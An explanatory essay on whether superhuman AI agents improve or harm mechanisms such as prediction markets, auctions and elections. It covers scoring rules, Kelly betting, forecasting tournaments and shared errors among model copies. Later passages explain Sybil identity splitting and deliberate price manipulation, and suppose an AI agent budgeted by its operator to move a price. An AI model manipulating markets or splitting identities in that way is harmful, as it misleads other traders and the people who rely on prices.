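# Which mechanisms superhuman AI participants improve and which they harm

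## Mechanisms, neutrality and what a superhuman participant brings

A mechanism is a set of rules and incentives that turns the actions of many participants into one result, such as a price, an election winner or an allocation of scarce goods. The term comes from mechanism design, the branch of game theory that studies how to choose rules that work well even when every participant pursues their own interests. Markets, votes, funding schemes and queues are all mechanisms, and people designed nearly all of them for other people. AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf with little supervision, have begun to take part too, and some may be far better than any human at what a given mechanism rewards.

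In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if some event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who believes the event is 70% likely will buy at 60 cents, because each contract is worth 70 cents to her on average, and her buying pushes the price up. Onlookers read the resulting price as a probability. In an election, voters cast ballots that determine the winner. Their incentive is influence over the result, since they earn nothing for voting well. In a ticket queue, the only action is turning up, and the earliest arrivals get tickets in exchange for hours of waiting.

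A prediction market is an information-aggregating mechanism, meaning that its purpose is to produce an accurate output from what participants know. It has a right answer to find because the event will either happen or not. Elections and queues are equal-voice mechanisms, whose purpose includes giving each person the same weight or the same chance. A queue does this only roughly, since a rich person can pay someone else to stand in line, but it relies on the physical fact that one body can hold only one place.

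### Credible neutrality

People accept the results of some mechanisms and resent those of others, and the amount at stake does not explain the difference. Vitalik Buterin (2020), a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, noticed that people who object when a government spends 5% of GDP on chosen projects or industries often accept the much larger reallocations that the same government causes by enforcing property rights. He attributed this to a property he called credible neutrality.

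A mechanism is credibly neutral if anyone can see from its design that it favours no specific people. Examples are a 20-year patent for any invention and Ethereum's rule at the time that anyone who "mines a block" (does the computing work that adds a batch of transactions to the chain) gets 2 units of its currency. A rule that gives Bob 1,000 coins because he has written a lot of code is not credibly neutral, even if Bob deserves them, and neither is a committee that hands out $1 billion to people trying to cure cancer. The rule must be fair, and participants must be able to see that it is fair and that everybody else can see it too. Otherwise each of them has to worry that the others will walk away.

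Buterin gave four rules for building such mechanisms:

1. Write no specific people and no specific outcomes into the mechanism. Results should emerge from what participants do, as a market discovers that Charlie's widgets are useless when people stop buying them.
2. Publish the rules and let anyone verify that the mechanism follows them. What each participant put in can stay secret, as on a ballot paper.
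3. Keep it simple. A designer with fifty interacting parameters can probably find settings that deliver any result he likes. With one or two, he can favour broad groups such as the rich, but he can't pick out his friends.
4. Don't change it too often. Every revision gives the designer a fresh chance to favour particular people, whose circumstances he now knows.

He did not think neutrality could ever be total, because people's very different capabilities and needs limit how fairly a neutral mechanism can treat them. Block rewards, for example, favour whoever has cheap electricity and good access to hardware, and markets favour the wealthy. He also insisted that a mechanism has to solve the problem it exists for. Where no neutral solution was available yet, he would temporarily accept an imperfect one, such as a central authority that filters out accounts not belonging to a unique human.

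Towards the end of the essay, he lists mechanisms that he considered credibly neutral, at least in theory. Prediction markets come first, followed by quadratic voting and quadratic funding. (Quadratic voting lets people buy extra votes on an issue at a rising price; quadratic funding tops up private donations from a common pool, in a way that favours projects with many separate donors.) All three pass his test, since their rules don't name anybody. But the quadratic formulas assume that each account is one person, whereas a prediction market pays traders for being right, whoever or whatever they are.

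Buterin conceded that participants have unequal capabilities, but only ordinary ones, such as cheaper electricity or more money. This leaves open whether one neutral rule still serves everyone when some participants are superhuman. An obvious conjecture is that a superhuman participant improves mechanisms that aggregate information and harms those that give everyone an equal voice. Testing this requires specifying what the participant is better at and what would count as an improvement.

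### Five advantages

Existing mechanisms are built on assumptions about the people who use them. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Market Is the Reward*, observe that market designers worked around human limits: people have little attention, find strategic play difficult, and trust signals that are hard to fake. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, find the same in economic institutions generally. A service contract, for instance, ties together a lasting identity, a skill, a duty, a liability and a claim to payment. This makes sense when skilled workers can't be copied and each remains one person for life, but neither condition has to hold for software.

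A superhuman participant is an AI agent that beats the best humans at what the mechanism rewards, whether that is forecasting, strategy, speed or controlling many accounts. Whether an agent is superhuman therefore depends on the mechanism. A crude ticket-buying script is superhuman in an online queue. In a large election, a brilliant forecaster with one ballot has the same voting power as anyone else.

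*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) surveys the ways a mind running on a computer might outdo a human one, from faster hardware to freedom from human biases. Five advantages matter most for mechanisms, and they should be considered separately because a rule can reward one without rewarding the others.

Better information includes both knowing facts that others lack and drawing sounder inferences from facts that everyone has. This advantage is the source of the large prediction-market profits that AI developers describe in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

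Better strategy is different from better knowledge, since two participants can know the same things and act on them differently. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) gives the example of a bidder who values an item at $100 but bids $70, because she expects to win anyway and pay less. Likewise, a voter whose favourite is A may vote for B to keep C out. Humans strategise like this inconsistently, because it takes effort and a good model of everyone else. Chen and colleagues think AI agents are new in that they will strategise as far as a rule rewards it, and can also take over functions of the market itself.

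Speed is an advantage wherever a rule rewards whoever comes first, and even small margins add up. Sotala calculates that a mind running 10% faster gains more than an extra month over a year. The margins may be large. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that computer clocks tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire, and infer that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware.

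Anyone with the files and the hardware can also copy an AI program almost at once, whereas a human worker takes two or three decades to raise and train. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) lists this replicability, along with speed and low cost, among the key differences between AI agents and human workers. Copying makes skill less scarce, but Gurney and Morstatter point out that it does not abolish scarcity, because each copy still needs computing power, time and access.

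The fifth advantage is easy coordination among copies. Large human groups often fail to act on a shared interest because every member would rather let the others do the work, a problem Sotala takes from the economist Mancur Olson. Copies that share one goal and have no private interests have no reason to free-ride. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) also notes that software can automate the creation, running and coordination of many identities. But copies of one agent tend to share the same blind spots, so Chen and colleagues would count their agreement as a single source of evidence.

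### Strategy-proofness and identity splitting

Designers can remove some of these advantages by choosing a strategy-proof rule, under which no participant can gain by misreporting preferences, whatever the others do. The standard example is the sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding less than the item is worth to you cannot lower the price you pay, and may lose you the item. Bidding more helps you win only when you would have to pay more than the item is worth to you. Even a superhuman bidder therefore does no better by misstating its value than by bidding it truthfully.

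Strategy-proofness does not protect against identity splitting, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack, where one actor uses many identities to gain more influence or a larger share. A majority vote between two candidates is strategy-proof, because nobody gains by voting for the one they like less. But one supporter of A with three accounts outvotes two supporters of B with one account each.

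The trick is harder to see in auctions. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a sale of two items, A and B, under a generalised second-price rule. The seller picks the allocation with the highest total reported value, and each winner pays the smallest amount that would still have won. Alice and Bob both want the pair and have no use for a single item. Bob values the pair at $100 and Alice values it at $80. If both bid honestly, Bob wins and pays $80. But Alice could register twice, bidding $80 for A under one name and $80 for B under the other. Together these bids beat Bob's $100. Each identity pays $20, because with $80 already bid on the other item, $20 would have been enough to match Bob. Alice gets both items for $40, half of what they are worth to her, and Bob gets nothing even though he values them more.

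A rule is false-name-proof if no participant can gain by taking part under several identities. The usual formal definition also requires strategy-proofness, so the condition is strictly stronger than strategy-proofness alone. Older theory mostly left this problem out. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) explains that classical mechanism design treats every reported identity as a separate agent and states its guarantees about identities rather than about the participants behind them. This treatment is wrong when anyone can create identities for free, though it does no harm when they are expensive.

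Copying an agent and splitting an identity are easy to confuse, but either can happen without the other. A person can split their identity across five e-mail addresses without any AI, and a firm can run a thousand copies of an agent behind one account. Gurney and Morstatter examined this distinction in a small simulation, in which sixteen providers and sixteen exact copies of their planning software served eight customers, who posted 64 tasks. Under one set of rules, each copy counted as a new supplier, which made 40 economic participants. Under another, the original owners licensed the copies and temporary executors with no accounts did the work, which made 24. Under a third, the copies became successors that shared duties with the originals. The software did exactly the same work each time, so whether a copy counted as a new participant depended on the rules.

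The number of accounts can be a very poor guide to the number of people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human principals, or close to 90 agents each.

### Three yardsticks

Whether a superhuman participant improves or harms a mechanism depends on the measure used. One measure is the quality of the result, which means accuracy when there is a truth to find and efficiency when there are goods to hand out. An outcome is efficient if the goods go to those who value them most. Strategic bidding can prevent this even when nobody uses false names. For example, a bidder who values an item at $100 but bids $70 loses to a more cautious rival who values it at $90 and bids $80.

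The distribution of gains among participants is a separate matter. A market can arrive at an excellent price while one trader collects all the profit. Chen and colleagues keep the two apart in their formal statement of the design problem. Write θ for the rules that the designer chooses and r(θ) for the way people and agents end up behaving under those rules. The designer's task is then

$$\max_{\theta}\; J(\theta, r(\theta)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U_h(\theta, r(\theta)) \ge F_h \ \text{ for every person } h.$$

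J measures how well the market does as a whole, for example the accuracy of its prices after costs. U is how well each person fares, and F is a floor for that person, such as what they would get in the existing market. A new participant could easily raise J and still push someone's U below their F.

A result is legitimate when the people bound by it, including those who lost, accept it because they regard the procedure as fair. Buterin's later essay *The Most Important Scarce Resource is Legitimacy* (2021) explains that each person goes along with a result because they expect everyone else to. Acceptance can therefore disappear faster than private opinions change, since someone who still thinks a result is fair has little reason to stand by it alone.

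The same event can score differently on the three yardsticks. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had its Claude models buy and sell real belongings for 69 employees, with no human stepping in once the bargaining began. In two of the four parallel runs, people were randomly assigned either the stronger model, Opus 4.5, or the weaker Haiku 4.5. The same seller sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer in two runs, for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Efficiency was unchanged because the bike ended up with the same person, but the distribution shifted by $27 in the seller's favor. Across the experiment, Opus agents earned $2.68 more than Haiku agents when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying it. The median price was $12.

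The participants hardly noticed the difference between the models. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. But they answered before Anthropic told them that the models differed, and people may be less forgiving of a bad price once they learn that the other side had the better agent.

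## How a prediction market turns a better forecaster into a better price

In a prediction market, a trader who wants to profit from a better forecast has to trade on it, and the trades move the price. A stronger trader therefore changes the market's result, whereas the stronger bargaining agent in the folding bike sale changed only who got the money. Under the economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, a trader's profit depends only on how much the trade improved the forecast.

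### The market scoring rule

On an ordinary exchange, nobody can buy until somebody is willing to sell, so questions that interest few people attract few trades. Hanson put an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price, on the other side of every trade. A sponsor who wants the question answered supplies the money the program may lose.

Write qᵢ for the number of $1 contracts, or shares, on outcome i that traders hold. The program works out its charges from a cost function,

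$$C(q) = b \ln \sum_i e^{q_i/b},$$

and a trader whose purchase changes the holdings from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The sponsor chooses the constant b. The larger it is, the more shares it takes to move the price. The price of outcome i is the rate at which C rises as people buy shares in it:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i/b}}{\sum_j e^{q_j/b}}.$$

These prices always add up to 1, as probabilities must. In a yes/no market where nobody has traded yet, both prices are 0.50.

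A little algebra turns this into a formula for profit. Pushing the price of Yes up from p₀ to p₁ costs b ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)). If the event happens, the shares pay out more than they cost, and the trader is left with a profit of

$$b \ln \frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

If it doesn't happen, the shares are worthless and the trader loses the whole cost.

Suppose b is 100, the price stands at 0.60, and an AI works out that the true probability is 0.80. It buys 98.1 Yes shares for $69.3, which takes the price to 0.80. If the event happens, the AI gains 100 × ln(0.80/0.60), or $28.8. If not, it loses the $69.3. Its expected gain is therefore 0.8 × 28.8 − 0.2 × 69.3, or about $9.2.

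The AI maximizes its expected gain by stopping at 0.80, where the last share costs almost exactly the 80 cents it is worth. Its expected gain would have been only $6.6 if it had stopped at 0.70, and $4.7 if it had continued to 0.90. A trader who cares only about the current trade therefore does best by moving the price to its honest belief. The rule also penalizes overconfidence. If the right probability had been 0.60 all along, buying until the price reached 0.80 would have lost $10.5 on average.

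The sponsor's loss is capped, however good the traders are. Suppose the market opens at 0.50, a human trader moves the price to 0.60, and the AI then moves it to 0.80. If the event happens, the human makes $18.2 and the AI makes $28.8. The total, $47.0, is what a single trader would have earned by moving the price from 0.50 to 0.80, because the intermediate price cancels when the logarithms are added. The sponsor's loss therefore depends only on the opening price, the final price and the outcome. Since no price can go above 1, the sponsor of a yes/no market that opens at 0.50 never loses more than b ln 2, here $69.3. The loss approaches that limit only when the final price was close to certainty on the correct answer. If the traders leave the price further from the correct answer than it was at the opening, they pay the sponsor.

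The same cancelling makes identity splitting pointless. If the AI uses one account to move the price from 0.60 to 0.70 and another to move it from 0.70 to 0.80, the accounts make $15.4 and $13.4, which is $28.8 again. Alice could halve her auction bill by bidding under two names, but she would gain nothing by using two names with this market maker. An operator could make splitting worthwhile by adding rules that apply per account, such as a sign-up bonus or a limit on each account's stake.

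A trader that plans to trade again later has less reason to be honest at first, since it might push the price the wrong way and then profit from correcting the errors of the traders it misled.

### How a newcomer with little money gains influence

The AI in the example had enough money to move the price to its own belief. Where traders bet against one another, a newcomer who forecasts very well but has little money can hardly move the price. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) worked out what happens to such a market over a long series of bets in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*.

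They assumed that every trader follows the Kelly rule, which sets the share of wealth to stake for the fastest long-run growth. A trader who believes an event has probability p stakes the fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of their wealth on it when the price m is lower than p. With a belief of 0.80 and a price of 0.60, the trader stakes half their wealth.

When all traders bet this way, purchases and sales balance at a price equal to the average belief, weighted by wealth:

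$$m = \sum_i w_i\, p_i,$$

where wᵢ is trader i's share of all the money in the market. An AI with 1% of the money that believes 0.80, among humans who all believe 0.60, moves the price only to 0.602.

But the bets then multiply each trader's share of the wealth by pᵢ/m if the event happens and by (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − m) if it doesn't. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, with a trader's share of the wealth in place of the prior probability that the trader is right. Traders who forecast well therefore gain influence over the price without anyone having to identify them.

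Suppose the AI is right and the traders bet on many similar events, 80% of which happen. Each event that happens multiplies the ratio of the AI's wealth to everyone else's by 0.80/0.60, and each one that doesn't halves it. On average, the logarithm of the ratio rises by 0.092 per bet. This equals the expected profit of $9.2 from the earlier example divided by b, because both calculations use the same logarithms. After about 50 bets, the AI will typically hold half the money and the price will be near 0.70. After 100, it will hold about 99% and the price will be within a cent of 0.80.

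Beygelzimer and colleagues also proved a guarantee that covers every possible sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary picks. They measured accuracy by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. A forecast of 0.80 costs 0.22 if the event occurs and 1.61 if it does not. Let L be the total log loss of the market price over all the bets and Lᵢ the total for trader i's own beliefs. Then, for every trader,

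$$L \le L_i + \ln \frac{1}{w_i},$$

with wᵢ now standing for the trader's share at the start. The proof is short. Trader i ends up with a share of wᵢ exp(L − Lᵢ), and nobody can own more than the whole market.

For the AI that starts with 1%, the total extra loss is at most ln 100, or about 4.6, no matter how many bets are in the series. Over 1,000 bets, that is less than 0.005 per bet, so in the long run the price is about as good as the AI's forecasts or better.

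The inequality also limits the damage if the AI forecasts badly. The humans start with 99% of the money, so if we treat them as one trader, the market's total loss can exceed the loss they would have had alone by at most ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01. Under these assumptions, letting in a newcomer with a small stake could make the market much more accurate, with almost no risk of making it less so.

Splitting money among copies of an agent doesn't change its influence on the price. Together, a hundred copies with 0.01% of the money each move the price exactly as much as one agent with 1%, whereas in an election they would cast a hundred votes. If all the copies are wrong in the same way, though, their full combined stake pushes the price in the wrong direction.

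The model makes demanding assumptions. It assumes that no money enters or leaves the market, but in practice an AI may withdraw its winnings every month and gamblers deposit their wages. It also assumes that traders ignore their own effect on the price, which is hardly plausible for a trader that owns half the market. The result only compares the price with the best trader's forecasts, so if no trader knows anything about the outcome, the price won't be informative either.

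An agent's influence on the price also depends on how it stakes its money. Many gamblers bet only a fraction of the Kelly amount to reduce risk, and their weight in the price shrinks in proportion. If the AI has half the money but bets a quarter of the Kelly amount against humans who bet the full amount, the price is 0.64 instead of 0.70. A good forecaster who stakes badly can also lose its money to a poorer forecaster who stakes well, which moves the price toward the poorer forecaster's estimate. Beygelzimer and colleagues therefore suggested that prediction markets might offer Kelly betting as a built-in option.

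### Markets too small for people

An expected gain of $9.2 is little pay for careful research, so a human expert will ignore such a question unless the sponsor raises b, which raises the sponsor's possible loss by the same factor. Fernau's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Synergies Between AI and Blockchains* reports that Buterin considered the most viable short-term use of AI to be as a player in games designed by humans, and that he singled out prediction markets where the payout is too small to interest a person. According to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin details four ways cryptocurrency and AI can overlap*, he expected AI players to let existing mechanisms work "at a much more micro scale".

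He has since used the name "info finance" for the wider class of mechanisms that use financial incentives to reveal the truth. One application he had in mind was scientific peer review, where there are far more claims than experts with time to check them.

By a rough calculation, an AI forecaster needs a much smaller subsidy than a human one. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for an AI forecast that took five minutes and cited 212 sources. At that price, the AI in the worked example breaks even with b at about 87, so the sponsor risks at most $61. A person who charged $1,000 for the same work would need b to be about 10,900, and the sponsor would risk up to $7,600. Both estimates are too low, since forecasters must also pay for research on questions where the price turns out to be right already.

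If forecasts are this cheap, a sponsor could skip the market and ask the AI. Astral Codex Ten points out that traders look for gaps between a question's wording and its author's intent, while an AI adviser with no money at stake can answer the question as intended. For questions that public information can settle, direct forecasts may well replace small markets. But a market can still draw out private knowledge from people the sponsor would never have thought to ask, and it shifts weight to the best forecaster even when nobody knows in advance which one that is.

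### AI agents trading with one another

Trading on private knowledge is harder than forecasting from news. Each trader may hold one piece of the answer and must infer the other traders' pieces from how those traders move the price. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) had AI agents trade under Hanson's rule, with b set to 100, to test whether they can make these inferences.

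Three agents with £1,000 each took turns trading on whether a company's profits would exceed 1 million. The answer depended on three hidden facts, such as whether sales in country A had passed 1 million, and each fact was equally likely to be Yes or No. Together, the agents always knew enough to determine the answer. A theorem by Michael Ostrovsky implies that fully rational traders should reach the right price in all four versions of the game that Galanis used, even if they trade strategically over several rounds.

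In the Easy version, each trader knew one of three facts, and the answer was Yes if at least two of the facts were Yes. All three were Yes. The first trader, who knows that one fact is Yes, should move the price to 0.75. The second trader can tell from this price that the first trader's fact was Yes, since a No would have led to 0.25. Because the second trader's own fact is also Yes, they can move the price to 1.

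In the Medium and Hard versions, the answer was Yes only if all three facts were Yes. In the Medium version, one fact was No and the last trader knew it, so that trader could work out the answer without considering the other traders. In the Hard version, all three facts were Yes, and the last trader had to infer the other two from the earlier prices.

For the Very Hard version, Galanis adapted a logic puzzle in which people can see everyone's face but their own. Each trader knew the other two traders' facts but not their own, and the answer was Yes if exactly two of the three facts were Yes. Again all three were Yes, so the correct answer was No. The first and second traders each see two Yeses, so each can only price the answer at 0.50. If the third trader's fact were No, the second would see one Yes and one No. The second would also know that their own fact was Yes, because otherwise the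 first would have seen two Noes and moved the price to 0. The second would therefore have moved the price to 1. Since the price stayed at 0.50, the third trader can infer that their own fact is Yes and that the answer is No.

Galanis formed twelve teams from eight models, ranging from small open ones to Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, and ran 1,772 markets in January 2026. He also varied the opening price, the number of rounds, whether agents could post comments, and whether he instructed them to plan ahead. In April he ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

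| Version | Median probability of the right answer, all January teams | Markets ending within 0.1 of the truth, four strongest January teams | The same, April teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | almost 1 | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | almost 1 | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 0.73 | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very Hard | 0.50 | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The typical market did well when traders had to reason about what one other person knew, but no better than a coin toss when they had to reason about what others knew about others. People in laboratory experiments fail at about the same depth of reasoning. Comments, longer markets and instructions to plan ahead made no detectable difference to accuracy. In another 1,728 markets, Galanis told agents what had happened in the first 1,772, and this made no detectable difference either.

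More capable teams were more accurate on average, mainly because fewer of their markets ended near 0 when the answer was Yes or near 1 when it was No. Scores on a general index of model intelligence ranged from 7 to 46 across the January teams. Each additional point was associated with a 0.22 drop in average log loss, while the median hardly changed.

In the Very Hard version, stronger models were mostly less confident when they failed. Across all the January teams, 30.3% of these markets ended up confidently wrong, compared with 10.4% in April. The share that finished close to 0.50 rose from 37.6% to 66.0%. A price of 0.50 isn't misleading, but readers can't use it to judge which outcome is more likely. Developers have released stronger models since April, so these results may understate what agents can now infer from each other's trades.

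Profits depended on being better than the others. One more point of intelligence was associated with £14 more profit for the agent that had it, while a one-point rise in the group's average was associated with £11 less for each member. If all three agents improved by a point, each could expect only about £3 more. Most agents lost money because the scoring rule charged them for making prices worse, as it was designed to do. With perfect trading, the sponsor would have paid out an average of £25 per trader. Instead, traders lost an average of £46, and Gemini 3 Flash was the only model to make a profit.

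Unlike the agents in Galanis's experiment, an AI that joins human traders must interpret orders from people who bet on hunches and loyalties as well as knowledge, but it can also contribute its own forecasts. Galanis cites a field study by Bossaerts and colleagues (2024) of humans trading under the same scoring rule. Only a small minority of the participants were informed traders, but markets that included them forecast better than markets that did not. An AI would fill the same role as those traders if it were informed.

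### AI forecasters against humans

Forecasting tournaments make it easier to judge whether AI systems are informed enough. Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks people and bots for probabilities and scores them for accuracy, so participants don't need money or skill in placing bets. Since 2024 it has compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. In this comparison, a score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans were ahead.

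The bots scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, fell to −20.0 by the second quarter of 2025, and reached −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the latest round, the closest yet. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot, down from nine in spring.

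A price that draws on both the professionals and the bots could be more accurate than either group's forecasts if the two groups make different mistakes. The spring results are weak evidence that they do. Metaculus found that the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots were ahead on numerical questions and behind on yes/no and multiple-choice ones, though there were only 99 questions in all.

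The tournament also shows why the method of combining forecasts matters. When Wilson pooled all 274 bots in the summer round, regardless of their records, the score fell from −0.26 to −12.08 because weak forecasters outweighed strong ones. In a market of Kelly bettors, the weak forecasters would have lost most of their money, and with it their influence.

In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots compete as individuals on about fifty questions. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026, and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. Preseen had built a research process around its model. A plain Claude 4.5 Sonnet with a news feed finished 33rd of 1,130, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Much of a bot's skill therefore seems to come from what developers add to the model.

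Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, with the Cup still under way, a bot was leading and AI agents held five of the top ten places. Luck plays a large part over fifty questions, so the head-to-head comparison is better evidence of skill. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, attributes the bots' progress more to stamina than to judgement, because a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

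Even a forecaster who matches the best humans may have nothing to add to a market price. The price already reflects what many well-informed people know, so a newcomer improves it only by knowing something more. ForecastBench is a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records). On some of its questions, forecasters see the current market price before they answer. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But *The copier line*, an analysis of the market questions, found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they saw and that none demonstrably beat it.

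There may also be a limit to how much better any forecaster can get. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, because much of the error comes from chance and good forecasters have already removed most of the rest. If so, AI would do little to improve the price in a busy election market, though it could still improve prices a lot in markets that no trained human follows.

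### Real money

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave AI models real money to trade on two large exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket. Six leading models each received $10,000 and traded on Kalshi without human direction from 12 January to 9 March 2026, making decisions every 15 to 45 minutes. They could search the web and keep notes, but had little other support. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their starting money. On Polymarket, where they began trading in February and could pick from the whole range of questions, the average loss was only 1.1%. Models that did more research did not perform better.

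The agents' trades were too small to affect prices, so the experiment tests whether the models could forecast better than the market. On Kalshi, they evidently did not forecast well enough to cover their mistakes and trading costs. Larger trades might have made Kalshi's prices worse while the agents still had money to trade. But as the Kelly model implies, losses would have shrunk the stakes of agents that kept getting it wrong, which would have limited the harm.

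Makers of purpose-built forecasting systems report very different results. Preseen's founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. He said it could not do so again because it had already taken the easy profits and similar systems were starting to compete for the rest. Profits should shrink in this way if the bots are correcting prices, because each time a bot buys an underpriced contract, it pushes the price closer to the correct one.

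His account fits the tournament results. By automating the search, an AI can check hundreds of markets a week, including many that a skilled human would not think worth an afternoon's work. It can make money and improve prices in those markets even if its judgment is no better than that of the best humans. But Kalshi matches traders with each other, so the $2 million came from the traders on the other side, not from a sponsor rewarding better forecasts.

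## How capable traders can spoil a prediction market, and who pays them

Capable traders don't always make prices more accurate. Copies of one model can all make the same mistake, a rich trader can push a price on purpose, and someone who can influence the event, or the vote that settles the bets, doesn't need to forecast the outcome. Honest forecasters cause a different problem, because their profits on an exchange come from other traders. If those traders quit, there may be nobody left to pay for the next forecast.

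### Copies that share their mistakes

A crowd's average guess can be more accurate than its members' guesses because some people guess too high and others too low, so their mistakes partly cancel. Copies of one AI model tend to err in the same direction, so their mistakes cancel less.

Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of forecasters. Suppose that each of N forecasters makes errors with variance σ², and that the errors of any two have correlation ρ, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err alike. The average of their forecasts then has an error variance of

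$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,\bigl[1 + (N-1)\rho\bigr].$$

With unrelated errors it would be σ²/N. The group therefore does only as well as a smaller group of independent forecasters, whose number is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}.$$

If ρ is 0.5, ten forecasters are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. A thousand are equivalent to 1,000/500.5, or just under 2. The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ.

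Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured the correlation between traders' errors in markets made up entirely of AI agents. They gave ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, $100 each and had them trade under Hanson's rule on questions with one right and one wrong answer. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market favoured the right answer 67.6% of the time, while a single copy working alone was right 70.2% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. Raising the number of copies from 5 to 40 made no clear difference.

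When agents answered separately, the correlation between copies of the same model still averaged 0.68 across four model families, so the copies were not just following one another's trades. The correlation between models from different families averaged 0.40, which would make ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimization, a stage of training that teaches a model to give answers that judges prefer. In the Tulu 3 models, this stage raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 for the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the version with 70 billion parameters. But it also raised the larger model's accuracy from 67.9% to 78.1%.

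Shared errors are therefore a problem only if the crowd that the copies replace would have been more accurate. If the errors of ten human forecasters have a correlation of 0.2, their average is as accurate as that of 3.6 independent humans. The average of a thousand copies with a correlation of 0.7 is as accurate as that of 1.4 independent copies. The copies' average will still be more accurate than the humans' if the error variance of one copy is less than 40% of one human's. A superhuman forecaster might meet that condition, but one only slightly better than the humans would not.

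The correlation of 0.70 may be higher than real traders would show. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test that targets popular misconceptions, and models trained on the same internet text will tend to make the same mistakes on it. The models were also small and far less capable than today's best systems. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, though its copies may still make them on the same questions.

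The formula describes a simple average, whereas a market price depends on how much money each trader stakes. Suppose copies of one AI model hold 60% of the money and all overestimate a probability by 10 points, while everyone else is right on average. In the Kelly model, the price is then 6 points too high. Begin and colleagues suggest that exchanges monitor the effective number of forecasters and consider having traders disclose which AI model they use.

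### Pushing the price on purpose

Some traders want to move a price because something outside the market depends on it. For example, a candidate may bet on herself to look like a winner. The usual reply is that such a trader loses money to better-informed traders, and Hanson's rule gives the size of the loss.

Suppose the right price is 0.50 and b is 100. Pushing the price up to 0.70 costs the manipulator $8.7 on average. Whoever pushes it back to 0.50 gains exactly what the manipulator loses, whether or not the event happens. In *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, Hanson and Oprea (2009) built a model in which this reward makes prices more accurate on average. The other traders don't know which price the manipulator wants, and the more uncertain they are about this, the more they stand to gain by becoming informed.

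Hanson and Oprea had already tested manipulation in the laboratory with David Porter in 2006. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes the set-up. An asset paid one of three amounts. Half the traders knew one of the two amounts it would not pay, and the other half knew the second, so together they had enough information to identify the amount it would pay. Some traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median price. The rest expected these traders to push prices up and allowed for it, and the manipulation failed.

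Porter's later experiment with Deck and Lin had the opposite result. Eight traders each received a clue that was right two times in three. If six of the eight clues pointed to an event, its probability given all the clues was 94%. Other participants, the forecasters, watched the market and invested according to what they thought would happen. The manipulators knew the answer, had plenty of cash, and earned money only when the forecasters invested in the wrong outcome, so unlike the manipulators of 2006, they didn't have to weigh a bonus against their trading losses.

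These manipulators destroyed the market's ability to pool the traders' clues, and they misled the forecasters. But the offers that nobody had yet accepted remained informative, so a careful reader could have learned more from them than from the last price. Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each treatment and deliberately designed the experiment to favour the manipulators. But an AI agent would have much the same incentives if its operator told it to move a price and gave it a budget to do so.

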